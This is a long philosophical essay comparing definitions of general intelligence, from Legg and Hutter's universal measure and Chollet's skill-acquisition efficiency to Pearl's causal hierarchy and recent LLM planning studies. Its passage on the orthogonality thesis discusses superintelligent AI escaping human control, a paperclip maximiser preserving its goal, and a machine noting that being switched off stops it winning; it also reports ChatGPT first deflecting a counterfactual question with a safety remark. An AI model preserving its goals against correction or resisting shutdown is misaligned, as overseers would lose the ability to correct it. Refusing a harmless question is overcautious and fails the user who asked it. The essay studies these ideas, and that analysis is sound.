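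That is awkward for a measure of *general* intelligence, though less so than the three-environment example suggests. The full sum includes many simple environments, and Legg and Hutter argue that only an agent that succeeds in most of them can get a high total. They also show that the formula ranks some familiar cases sensibly. For example, Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores below a crude learner that keeps a table of how well each action has worked and usually repeats the best one. Deep Blue played chess superbly but could do nothing else, and chess has a tiny weight because it takes many bits to describe. Legg and Hutter concede that much of the brain is specialised for human senses and that people might not score very highly compared with some learning algorithms. A low ranking for people would count against the definition, because humans are the one agreed example of general intelligence.

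Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition should state the ideal, which tests can then approximate. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) found that building a test from the formula "is not straightforward". *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights.

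### Who decides which environments are simple?

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Kolmogorov complexity is defined relative to a reference machine, an idealised computer that runs the programs. One machine can run another's programs through a translator program, so switching machines changes any K by at most the translator's length, which hardly matters for many purposes. But K is an exponent in the formula, so a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

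In the toy case, a different reference machine could reverse the ranking. If it gave the third environment the shortest program and the first the longest, the weights would be 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. Agent A's score would drop to 0.2125, below agent B's, which would stay at 0.4375.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the real measure has the same weakness in an extreme form. Marcus Hutter co-wrote both papers, so the result does not come from a hostile critic. Their main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run exactly and that gets the highest possible score if it uses the same reference machine as the measure. Once AIXI's first action is known, one can describe an environment in which that action brings zero reward for ever, while any other first action brings full reward for ever. One can then choose a reference machine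 for the measure on which this environment has such a short program that it gets nearly all the weight. AIXI's score is then close to 0, while the best available score is close to 1.

Conversely, for any rule of behaviour that a computer can follow, even "do nothing", some reference machine gives a score very close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that intelligence in this sense is "entirely subjective".

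Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that changing the machine can change the ranking, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. That defence may still hold, since Leike and Hutter call the machines in their own proofs unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory account of "natural". One could insist on a machine that needs only a short translator to and from some standard machine, but somebody would then have to pick the standard. The formula was supposed to avoid human judgments about which tasks matter, but choosing the machine requires such a judgment.

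The same paper also shows that a lookup machine like Block's can score arbitrarily close to AIXI if its table stores enough of AIXI's first moves, because rewards far in the future contribute almost nothing to the score. Legg and Hutter "simply do not care" whether a machine that succeeds across a huge range of environments does so with a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. Anyone persuaded by Block will think that the score measures the usefulness of intelligence instead of intelligence itself.

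### Does intelligence include judging the goals themselves?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "intelligence" much as Legg and Hutter do. In a passage quoted in *the domain of orthogonality*, he says he means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He needs this sense for his orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. An agent could be brilliant and want nothing except more paperclips. Bostrom introduces the usage with "for our purposes", so he is choosing a sense for his argument, not reporting what everyone means by the word.

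Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, ask whether the argument can keep to that sense. As they reconstruct it, the case for fearing superintelligent AI has two premises. The first is that AI far beyond human ability is a realistic prospect and would escape human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They say that "intelligence" means more of what humans have in the first premise, but only skill at serving a given goal in the second. Since humans can reflect on their goals and change them, a system with general intelligence should be able to do so too.

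Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier may be very good at carrying out orders, but the problem is always to fight and stay alive. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose the battle in order to win the war. Similarly, an adult playing chess with a small child may see that the point is for both to enjoy themselves, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon think that if a machine can step outside its task and notice, for example, that it can't win at Go if somebody switches it off, it should also be able to notice that some things matter more than winning at Go. Allowing the first thought but ruling out the second seems arbitrary to them.

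In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that all intelligence can be seen as instrumental. He grants that a superintelligent agent could reflect on its final goal. But to decide whether another goal would be better, it needs a criterion, and the only one it has is the goal it started with. A paperclip maximiser that considers switching to protecting ecosystems will ask which choice leads to more paperclips, and will usually keep its goal. It might switch under duress, but it would still do so for the sake of paperclips. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser changes its goal, and offers a permanent heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does.

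Häggström points out that the claim that such a machine cannot have certain thoughts is ambiguous, because having a thought can mean considering it or accepting it. The machine can consider whether killing everyone has negative value. Whether it accepts that claim depends on whether the claim is true, since intelligence includes avoiding false conclusions, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "negative value" means fewer games won, the claim is false for a machine that cares only about Go.

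Häggström has the stronger case on the examples. The general who gives up a battle is serving the larger goal of winning the war, and the adult who loses the game on purpose is serving the goal of a pleasant afternoon. Both show only a broader grasp of means and ends. Reflection on final goals is a harder case, but the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Both accept that a generally intelligent agent would be *able* to ask whether its goal is worth having. They disagree about what it would conclude, which depends on whether any standard of value exists apart from the agent's own goals. That is an old question in ethics that a definition of intelligence can't settle.

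Häggström claims that all intelligence is instrumental, and says he would be hard pressed to name any aspect of it that does not serve some goal or other. That is true if proving a theorem counts as serving the goal of proving it. Legg and Hutter use the idea of a goal just as broadly when they remark that, with a little imagination, almost any game, problem or test fits their framework. In this broad sense, "skill at reaching goals" means doing well at anything, so it is hardly surprising that general intelligence is the same thing. The identity is a substantial claim, and might be false, if the phrase is used in the narrow sense of skill at working out which means lead to which ends.

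### Skill, or the speed of acquiring it?

The most influential rival view is that skill is the wrong thing to measure. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that developers can make a system excel at almost any given task by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training data, even if it can't cope with a new task. A person who plays chess well must have learned the game from nothing, so their skill is evidence of a wider ability to learn, whereas a chess program's skill is mainly evidence of its programmers' intelligence.

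Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. This definition takes into account what the system knew at the start (its priors), how much relevant experience it received, and how far each task required it to go beyond that experience.

He measures the last of these, generalisation difficulty, with the same notion of program length that Legg and Hutter use. He compares the shortest program that performs perfectly on the training examples with the shortest that performs well enough on the real task. The difficulty is the share of the second program that someone who already had the first would still have to write. It ranges from 0, when the first program also works on the real task, to 1, when the first program is no help in writing the second.

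In Chollet's example, a system learns that the point −0.75 on a line is "false" and the point 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if greater than zero", but it fails when the next point, −0.1, is "true". A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearest one gets −0.1 right. Chollet concludes that to be ready for surprises, a system has to keep information that looks useless at the time. This is in tension with the idea that intelligence is mostly a preference for simplicity.

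Roughly, each task adds to a system's intelligence score in proportion to the task's difficulty divided by the sum of the system's priors and experience. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task of difficulty 0.6. One started with priors of 0.1 and needed experience of 0.2, which gives 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2. The other started with priors of 0.5 and needed experience of 0.7, which gives 0.6 ÷ 1.2 = 0.5. The first is four times as intelligent by this measure, even though both perform equally well.

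Chollet also rejects the universal scale. He argues that human minds are general only in the way that human bodies are, able to do far more than they evolved for but still specialised. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a handful of points but very bad at finding the longest one. He concludes that intelligence is always relative to some range of tasks, that choosing the range is a value judgement, and that the sensible range for AI is the human one. Chollet makes this choice openly, and Leike and Hutter's result shows that the universal measure needs a choice of the same kind.

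The two definitions differ mainly in how they treat knowledge that the system had from the start. An agent with a stored solution to every likely environment would get a very high score from Legg and Hutter but almost nothing from Chollet, who agrees with Block on this point. Legg and Hutter's measure does favour agents that learn quickly from data, since a slow learner misses rewards along the way. They leave out efficiency in computing power, arguing that a rat with human abilities would not be *more* intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

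Chollet's definition has the opposite weakness. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026), which proposes a similar ratio of useful structure gained to work expended, observes that the ratio falls to zero when a trained system stops learning, although we would not say that the system has lost all its intelligence. Chen and colleagues, in a passage quoted at Daily Nous, add that a chess master who took ten years to reach mastery plays as well as one who took one. Chollet could agree that the two are equally *skilled*, but ordinary usage of "intelligence" gives some credit for what a person can do now, however slowly they learned it. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) takes a sensible middle position, doubting that intelligence reduces to efficient learning but accepting efficient learning as a manifestation of it.

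Neither of the two definitions depends on whether a system wants anything. Chollet assumes that a system tries to produce successful programs and says that he does not model why it should. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* says that his definition applies whether or not a system sets its own goals, and warns that the ARC puzzles built on it may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. ARC-AGI-3 is a later member of the ARC family.

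### Clever people who choose badly

The psychologist Keith Stanovich has spent much of his career arguing that people with high IQs are not correspondingly good at matching means to ends. They should be if general intelligence were the same as instrumental rationality in the narrow sense.

In one of his favourite puzzles, Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at unmarried George, and if she isn't, married Jack is looking at her. More than 80% of people answer that it's impossible to tell. The reasoning is easy for anyone who thinks of trying both possibilities, but most people, including many with high test scores, don't think of it.

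*On the relative independence of thinking biases and cognitive ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) compared students' performance on a series of such tasks with their scores on the SAT, the American university entrance test. Many errors were essentially uncorrelated with ability, including the sunk-cost effect (persisting with something because you have already paid for it), framing effects (choosing differently between the same options when the wording changes), and some violations of the standard theory of choice under risk.

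Other errors, such as probability matching, did become rarer with ability. If seven cards in ten are red, a player who always bets on red wins 70% of the time. Many people instead bet on red about seven times in ten, which wins only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Higher scorers were more likely to find the better strategy.

Stanovich, West and Toplak later combined many tasks of this kind into a single long test, which they describe in *The Rationality Quotient* (2016). Total scores on it correlated at about 0.7 with cognitive ability, a strong relationship by the standards of psychology. The earlier results were probably near zero because a single task is a noisy measure and a sample of university students leaves out most people with low scores, both of which shrink correlations. But a correlation of 0.7 still leaves about half of the variation in one measure unexplained by the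 other, so the tests do not measure the same thing.

How strongly this counts against equating general intelligence with skill at reaching goals depends on what one takes IQ tests to measure. Legg and Hutter could say that a person who keeps spending on a failing project because of what they have already spent is less intelligent in that respect, and that IQ tests miss it. But nobody concludes from a student's sunk-cost errors that the student lacks general intelligence. General intelligence can therefore require at most a modest level of instrumental rationality. These studies can't show what that level is, because every participant could plan a day, cross a road and get to the laboratory on time.

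### An oracle with no goals of its own

A system that seems intelligent but pursues no goals, such as Chen and colleagues' oracle, also challenges the idea that general intelligence is skill at reaching goals. In the passage quoted at Daily Nous, they admit that even coding agents typically act only when a user sets a task. They think people confuse intelligence with autonomy because humans have both, and that autonomy matters for moral responsibility rather than for intelligence.

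Will Conner, who objected that a general intelligence must be able to form and pursue new goals, adds at Daily Nous that it must apply knowledge from one domain in another. He also points out that explaining why people confuse two things does not show that one can exist without the other.

The dispute is easier to settle if we distinguish having goals from being able to serve them, and final goals from the intermediate goals that lead to them. Suppose somebody asks a system to get medicine to a village, and the bridge is down. A system that couldn't form the new goal of finding a boat would lack something central to intelligence, and to that extent Conner is right. But finding a boat serves a goal that somebody else supplied. The system could pursue it without having decided, unprompted, that the village should have medicine.

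The oracle passes this test. Because it answers any question accurately, someone can ask it what to do now that the bridge is down, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. The oracle lacks only something to set it going, and a very simple program could do that by asking the questions and carrying out the answers. Together, the two would pursue goals as well as any agent.

Legg and Hutter come close to conceding that intelligence doesn't require goals of one's own. They allow that an agent with no objective might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but say that its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. In their framework the reward comes from the environment, so they measure an agent's ability to serve goals that somebody else has set.

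Some biologists and philosophers of biology would also require a system to construct its own tasks and keep itself in existence, as every living thing must. *A Matter of Time* (2026) points out that a system can acquire skill on a fixed benchmark without doing either. It proposes a corrected version of Chollet's measure that multiplies the skill gained per unit of data, energy, development and time by how well the system maintains its own viability. This may be a good measure of how much a system resembles an organism, but it seems too strong as a condition on intelligence, since a person on life support, whose survival depends entirely on others, can be as intelligent as anyone.

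### Planning and consistent choice in language models

LLMs are a useful case for the narrow identity because they are strong in language and mathematics, and researchers can separately test how well they match means to ends. One kind of test measures whether a model can find a sequence of actions that reaches a stated goal, and another measures whether its choices fit together well enough to serve any goal consistently.

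Blocksworld is a standard planning task in which the model has to rearrange stacks of blocks into a target pattern by moving one block at a time. *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities of the Reasoning Model o1* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2025) tested an early version of o1, the first of OpenAI's models trained to reason at length before answering, on 600 such problems. It solved 97.8% of them, but 52.8% when the names of the actions and objects were replaced with unrelated words, which leaves the logic unchanged. On problems with the original names that needed at least twenty steps, it solved about 24%. Changing the names would not affect a system that relied only on the logic of the problem, so part of the first score must have come from familiarity with blocks.

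Later models narrowed the gap. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on problems from an international planning competition. On the ordinary versions, GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a well-regarded planning program. Disguising the names still made all three models do worse, but by less than earlier studies had found with older models.

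A model can know how to solve a problem and still fail at a long plan because it makes a mistake in carrying it out. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models failed on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi once there were enough discs. Critics answered that the shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so fifteen discs need 32,767, more than a model can easily write out. A person working through that many moves without paper would do worse. The critics added that some of the river-crossing puzzles in the study had no solution.

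All of these puzzles state the goal exactly and list the permitted actions. Running a business comes with neither an exact goal nor such a list, and the losses of the AI-run shop in San Francisco suggest that success on the puzzles doesn't automatically carry over to it. One shop is weak evidence, but it is the kind of situation Conner had in mind.

Tests of consistent choice rest on the idea from economics that circular preferences can't serve any stable goal efficiently. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a little for each swap and end up with the drink they started with and less money. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked a range of LLMs to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of several hundred, and checked whether a single ranking could account for the answers. A single ranking fitted the answers of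 more capable models better. In the largest models, circular preferences made up less than 1% of the cases.

Other experiments found much less consistency. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave dilemmas to several LLMs and a sample of Americans, varying the wording so that the same action was sometimes the "yes" answer and sometimes the "no" answer. Most of the models leaned towards "no" whichever action it meant, so their advice could reverse with the phrasing. They also favoured inaction over action more strongly than people did.

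The two findings are compatible. A model can rank outcomes coherently when the question always takes the same form and still answer inconsistently when the form changes, much as framing affected the answers of Stanovich's students. These results describe models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Even perfect consistency would not settle whether a model has goals of its own, because an oracle that always recommended the best way to reach its questioner's goals would also give answers that fit a single ranking.

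## Why might prediction not be enough for causal reasoning?

Choosing good means to an end requires knowing what one's actions will cause, and skill at prediction does not guarantee this knowledge. A falling barometer predicts storms, but holding its needle up would not prevent one. The computer scientist Judea Pearl built a mathematical theory around the difference between predicting events and knowing the effects of actions. He and others have used it to argue that a system that only learns to predict cannot reach human-level intelligence. LLMs learn largely by predicting text, so the argument seems to apply to them.

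### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels, each with its own notation:

1. *Seeing*, P(y | x). This is the probability of y among cases in which x happens to be true. How many of the patients who take a drug recover?
2. *Doing*, P(y | do(x)). This is the probability of y if somebody makes x true by an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside instead of observing the value it happens to take. How many patients would recover if a hospital gave all of them the drug?
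3. *Imagining*, P(yₓ | x′, y′). This is the probability that y would have happened under x, given that x′ and y′ happened in fact. One patient took no drug and died. Would she have lived if she had taken it? The answer is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened had something been different.

A worked example shows how far apart seeing and doing can be. Suppose that a disease is mild in half of all patients and severe in the other half, and that the only available drug does nothing at all. Of the mild patients, 80% take it, and of the severe patients, 20% do. With or without the drug, 90% of mild patients and 30% of severe patients recover. For 1,000 patients, the hospital's records look like this:

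| | Took the drug | Of these, recovered | Took no drug | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 400 | 360 | 100 | 90 |
| Severe | 100 | 30 | 400 | 120 |
| All | 500 | 390 (78%) | 500 | 210 (42%) |

A system that learned from the bottom row would predict that 78% of patients who take the drug recover and 42% of those who don't. It would be right as long as patients kept choosing as they do now. But if the hospital gave the drug to everyone, 450 mild and 150 severe patients would recover, or 60% of the total. If it banned the drug, the same 600 would recover. In Pearl's notation, P(recovery | drug) = 0.78 but P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.60. The drug looks effective only because the people who take it tend to be less ill already.

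A statistician would correct for this by weighting the recovery rates of mild and severe patients who take the drug by each group's share of all patients: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.6. This correction is right only because severity affects who takes the drug. Suppose that, with a different disease, patients toss a coin to decide whether to take the drug, and the drug works by making the illness milder. 80% of those who take it end up with a mild case, compared with 20% of those who don't. Mild and severe cases recover at the same rates as before. Every number in the table is the same, yet giving the drug to everyone really would raise recovery to 78%. Collecting more records would not help, since the percentages would stay the same. The right calculation depends on whether the severity came before or after the drug, which the table doesn't record.

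Records can even make a harmful treatment look beneficial. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary drug: 74% of patients who take it survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if doctors gave it to everyone, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if they gave it to nobody. The drug saves people with a natural resistance to the disease and kills everyone else. Doctors prescribe it mainly to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant people have in this example, so it helps most of the people who get it.

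### Where experiments run out

A hospital can find P(y | do(x)) by running a randomised trial, which assigns treatment at random. But trials can't answer every counterfactual question, as another example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows. Suppose each patient has a hidden fair coin that was flipped before any treatment. In one world, the coin alone determines who lives. In another, patients with heads live only if treated, and patients with tails live only if untreated.

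| Patient's coin | Coin decides: treated | Coin decides: untreated | Match decides: treated | Match decides: untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | lives | lives | lives | dies |
| Tails | dies | dies | dies | lives |

In both worlds, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients in a trial live, so the treatment appears to have no effect. If a treated patient died, her coin must have been tails. The probability that she would have lived without treatment is then 0 if the coin alone decides, and 1 if the match decides, because in that case the treatment killed her.

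The researchers can't find out which world they are in, however many patients they enrol, because nobody can both treat a patient and leave her untreated. If the coin became visible, for instance through a genetic test, they could find out by running separate trials on heads patients and tails patients. Lawyers face the same difficulty. Pearl points out that a civil court holds a defendant responsible if the injury probably would not have happened without the defendant's actions, and no experiment can rerun the event.

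### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that gaps like these are almost universal. They represent a system by a *structural causal model*, a list of equations that give each variable's value in terms of other variables and unobserved background factors. The model also includes the probabilities of those factors. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value. Anyone who knew the full model could calculate the answer to any question at any of the three levels, but people usually have only data, and many different models fit the same data.

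According to the causal hierarchy theorem, for almost every such model, complete information at one level is not enough to answer every question at the next. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. One exception is a light that is on exactly when its switch is on and that nothing else affects, since experiments with the switch settle every counterfactual about the light. There are no exceptions between seeing and doing, because whenever two variables rise and fall together, one can write a model that fits the same data but in which a hidden factor drives both and neither affects the other. More computing power does not help, because the missing information isn't in the data.

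The theorem concerns what follows from data without assumptions, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against taking it to rule out causal inference in general. If we assume that severity comes before the drug, and that nothing else influences both drug-taking and recovery, the hospital's records are enough to give the right answer, 60%. Bareinboim (2025) describes the general procedure as an engine that takes a question, a set of data and a model of the assumptions, and determines whether the question can be answered. Some useful assumptions are mild. For example, researchers who assume that effects don't cancel out exactly can often recover part of the causal structure from observations.

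The proof applies to any reasoner, so a doctor who had only the table could not answer the causal question any better than a neural network could.

### Pearl's case against machine learning

Pearl had already argued from the three levels in 2018 that machine learning systems could not reason about actions or explanations, and so could not be the basis of human-level AI. In his view, systems that adjust themselves to fit data stay at the level of seeing, whatever they optimise, as long as they make "no reference to the world outside the data". In Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), he said that the achievements of deep learning "amount to just curve fitting".

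He uses human history to connect this to intelligence. Eagles and snakes developed sharp eyesight through millions of years of slow adaptation, a process he compares to machine learning. Humans took barely a thousand years to build eyeglasses and telescopes, because they could change a mental picture of the world and ask what would follow. The same ability lets people judge an untried policy, such as a ban on cigarettes.

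The argument assumes that observations alone do not settle what actions would do, and that learning systems have only observations. The theorem confirms the first premise, but the second is false of LLMs. A medical library contains reports of trials as well as hospital records. If one report describes a randomised trial of the useless drug, a system that learns to predict the library's text has to learn that 60% of patients recovered in each group. Training on prediction alone then lets it correctly answer whether giving patients the drug would help them recover.

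Pearl conceded this in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, an interview with his co-author, Mackenzie (2023). He had described to ChatGPT a firing squad in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner on their captain's signal, and asked whether the prisoner would have lived if the first soldier had not fired. ChatGPT first responded that shooting people is dangerous. After more prompting, it gave what Pearl called an "A+" answer, that the other soldier's shot would have killed the prisoner anyway. Pearl said he had to reconsider his proof, and that the restrictions "do not hold anymore" when the data is text.

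However, he said that ChatGPT has no causal model of its own, so someone who asked it about inoculations, in a problem with the same structure, would have to coax it from scratch. In the Making Sense podcast episode *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (January 2026), he added that LLMs summarise models of the world that people have written down instead of discovering such models from data. For example, doctors have already interpreted the information that LLMs receive about treatments.

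The prediction about inoculations was an empirical claim about a model from 2023, and no theorem supports it. The complaint about summaries accurately describes how LLMs learn medicine, but most people learn it the same way. Very few people who know that smoking causes cancer have run a study. The complaint would be serious if a system that learned from other people's results could never get results of its own.

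### Learning to experiment by reading about experiments

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a system that learns passively could learn *how* to find causes, much as a student might learn to do science from a textbook.

They first argued that an imitator could, in principle, learn causal reasoning. Suppose the training data are recordings of an expert who deals with many different systems of variables. Each time, the expert changes every variable in turn, watches what happens, and uses the results to reach a goal. The experimenting is a fixed routine, so an imitator can repeat it on a new system and produce the data about interventions that it needs. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the imitator never has to infer the effects of actions from observation alone.

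Lampinen and colleagues then tested this with an agent that learned only by imitating recordings. Each round had five variables, A to E, with a new set of causal links. D never affected E in the recordings, even indirectly, but was a major influence on E in the test. The agent had five experiments to discover this before it had to make E as large as possible. It came close to the best possible reward. Its choices also matched the best strategy more closely than they matched any of four simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had given the highest value or relying on correlations. Follow-up experiments confirmed that the agent had to intervene during the test rather than only observe.

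The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind had trained only to predict text. The task was a game in which one object differs from the others in colour, another in shape and another in texture, and a hidden rule determines which difference earns the reward. Before choosing, the player can alter objects to find out which difference counts. The prompt included four sample games that covered only two of the three possible rules. Chinchilla could still discover the third rule by experiment, but only if the samples included explanations or written reasoning.

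Explanations also strongly affected what agents learned in another experiment. The researchers trained agents on games in which the rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so the agents could not tell from the rewards which of the three mattered. Agents that also learned to predict explanations about shape chose by shape when different objects later had the unique colour, shape and texture.

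Lampinen and colleagues quote Pearl's 2018 argument and answer that passive data need not be observational, because it can include the results of experiments that others ran. They caution that their causal systems had a handful of variables and no feedback loops, and that the agents' inputs and outputs fitted the problem exactly. They also expect systems that learn by acting to do better than passive learners.

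Many current systems act as well as predict. A coding agent runs a program, reads the error, changes a line and runs it again, and each change is a small intervention. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark also requires a system to experiment. Pearl granted in 2023 that reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards for its actions, provides data about interventions, and he placed it at "level one and three-fourths". He said a chess program may learn that one move wins more often than another, but it can't infer anything about a third move it has never tried, or work out the combined effect of two actions from their separate effects.

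That is true of a program that only keeps a tally for each move. Whether it is true of a modern system depends on how well the system generalises. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Precup (2026) gave adults and a range of LLMs a version of the "blicket detector", a device that responds when someone puts the right objects on it. They could try any objects they liked. Sometimes one object was enough, and sometimes the device needed several together, which is the kind of combination Pearl had in mind. Some of the best models were almost as accurate as people, although they often explored less efficiently. People and models both found combinations harder.

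So machines are no longer limited to observations, either in what they read or in what they do. Even with experiments, neither a machine nor a person could determine which of the two coin worlds they were in. People answer counterfactual questions by relying on assumptions about how things work, and the theorem does not rule out a machine doing the same.

### The falling apple

Pearl argues from what a system can work out from its data, while Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023), in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, argue from what thinking is. "The apple falls" is a description, and "The apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation adds that any such object would fall, and that the apple would not have fallen but for the force of gravity. In their view, machine learning offers description and prediction, while explanation is "the mark of true intelligence". The word "mark"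 suggests an indicator, but they also call the ability to say what could and could not be the case the "most critical capacity of any intelligence", which makes it a necessary condition.

Chomsky and colleagues allow that predictive systems can predict what will happen if I open my hand. That is a claim about the effect of an action, which Pearl argued in 2018 was beyond such systems. Chomsky and colleagues place the limit at counterfactuals and the laws that underlie them.

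They support this with the philosopher Karl Popper's point that scientists look for theories that are powerful and improbable. Aristotle's theory that apples fall because the earth is their natural place explains little. Einstein's theory that mass bends space-time seems far less likely, but it explains why they fall. This suggests that a machine that deals only in probabilities would miss the best explanations. But the argument confuses the probability that a theory is true with the probability that a sentence stating it appears in a text. A physics textbook is very likely to state Einstein's theory, so a good predictor of text will produce it. The argument has more force for explanations that nobody has written down yet.

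The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then on leave to work at OpenAI, answered within days. Aaronson, in *The False Promise of Chomskyism*, replies to four complaints:

- Chomsky and colleagues had suggested that ChatGPT might misread "John is too stubborn to talk to". Aaronson tried the sentence, found that the program seemed to handle it correctly, and noted that they had not checked.
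- They had objected that it doesn't learn as humans do. He thought it had nevertheless thrown light on one part of human language ability, the part that predicts what comes next.
- They had objected that it would learn falsehoods from false data. He asked how it could be otherwise.
- They had called it amoral for refusing to take sides. He replied that OpenAI had chosen this for a consumer product.

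Aaronson's list doesn't include the apple, but it came up indirectly in the comments. A reader named Michael argued that a system that can't imagine counterfactuals only seems to explain things. Aaronson answered that, by that reasoning, language models only "seem-to-write-working-code" and will only seem to change civilisation. Michael replied that Bugs Bunny seems to be a rabbit until you try to cook the videotape, so the difference between seeming and being becomes clear under pressure.

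Aaronson's joke works for code, because a working program works no matter who or what wrote it. Michael is right that an imitation may fail in untried conditions, but that makes the dispute about explanation partly testable. Someone who has only memorised the sentence about gravity will give wrong answers about an apple in an orbiting spacecraft or a helium balloon. A system that kept answering such questions correctly would satisfy anyone who defines explanation by performance, but those who agree with Block would still want to know how it arrived at the answers.

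### Does intelligence begin with a model of the world?

Some cognitive scientists think prediction is the wrong place to start. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) argues that machines should build causal models that support explanation and understanding, rather than merely recognise patterns. This claim is about machines that think like people, so it does not rule out other kinds of intelligence.

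Joshua Tenenbaum, one of the co-authors, has since gone further in *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026). He argues that intelligence starts with the capacity to model a changing world, infer the likely effects of one's actions, and choose actions accordingly. In his view, brains have this capacity from the beginning, and it does not simply emerge from learning to predict patterns. A mouse has a brain about a thousand times smaller than ours, no language and no huge body of training data, yet it works out how to move objects to get what it wants.

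His main evidence comes from experiments with block towers. In a January 2025 study, LLMs that could process images named the colours of the blocks but struggled to match people's judgments about whether a tower would fall. Years earlier, Tenenbaum's colleagues had closely matched those judgments with a program that reconstructs the scene in three dimensions and simulates the next few moments, like a video game. With no extra training, the program also handled a new question, whether more red or more yellow blocks would land on the floor if someone bumped the table.

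The study scored the models on agreement with people, who misjudge some towers themselves, and it tested models that are now old. Later experiments with Tenenbaum's own remedy also complicate his case. His group used an LLM to turn a verbal description of the blocks into code for a simulation, and the results predicted people's judgments almost as well as the original program had. They built a similar system to judge the strength of athletes from match results. The LLM proposed the causal links, including that stronger athletes tend to try harder and how a stomach virus might affect a player, and a separate program calculated the consequences. The combination came closer to human judgments than the LLM did alone. This suggests the LLM already had much of the relevant causal knowledge but was weaker at reasoning from it consistently. A current agent that writes and runs its own simulations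 could make up for some of that weakness.

Tenenbaum says that trying to reach intelligence by training on ever more data is a bet worth making, "at least if you have a trillion dollars". He doubts that this is the best route to human-like intelligence, but a system could have a causal model whichever route its makers took.

Causal reasoning can mean foreseeing the effects of one's actions or explaining why things happen. A mouse can foresee some effects of its actions but can't explain why an apple falls. Chomsky and colleagues require the ability to explain, but they mostly assert, rather than argue, that every intelligence needs it. The ability to foresee effects is more plausibly necessary, because an agent without it could choose means to an end only by luck or habit. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt have tried to formalize and prove this idea.

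## Has it been proved that a general agent needs a causal model?

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent that keeps making good decisions under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximately correct causal model of that environment. The result holds regardless of the agent's design or how it learned. Whether it applies to everything people would call a general agent depends on how wide that range must be and on what counts as having learned a model.

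The idea appeared before the proof, in Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 "good regulator theorem", which is famous for the slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. According to Richens and Everitt, the theorem shows only that there is a best regulator that always responds to the same state in the same way. A regulator that does the same thing in every state fits that description without modelling anything.

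### Reading a causal model off an agent's choices

Richens and Everitt describe a decision task as a network of variables linked by cause and effect. Most of the variables describe the environment, one is the agent's decision, and one is the utility, a number that measures how well things turn out. They define good decisions under changing conditions with three terms:

- *Regret* is the utility that an agent loses on average by following its own rule for choosing instead of the best possible rule.
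- A *regret bound* is a limit that the agent's regret never exceeds.
- A *distributional shift* is a change in how often different situations arise. The theorem concerns shifts that come from interventions, such as fixing a variable at one value, reversing it, or choosing at random between several such changes.

The agent knows which shift has happened but can't practise under the new conditions.

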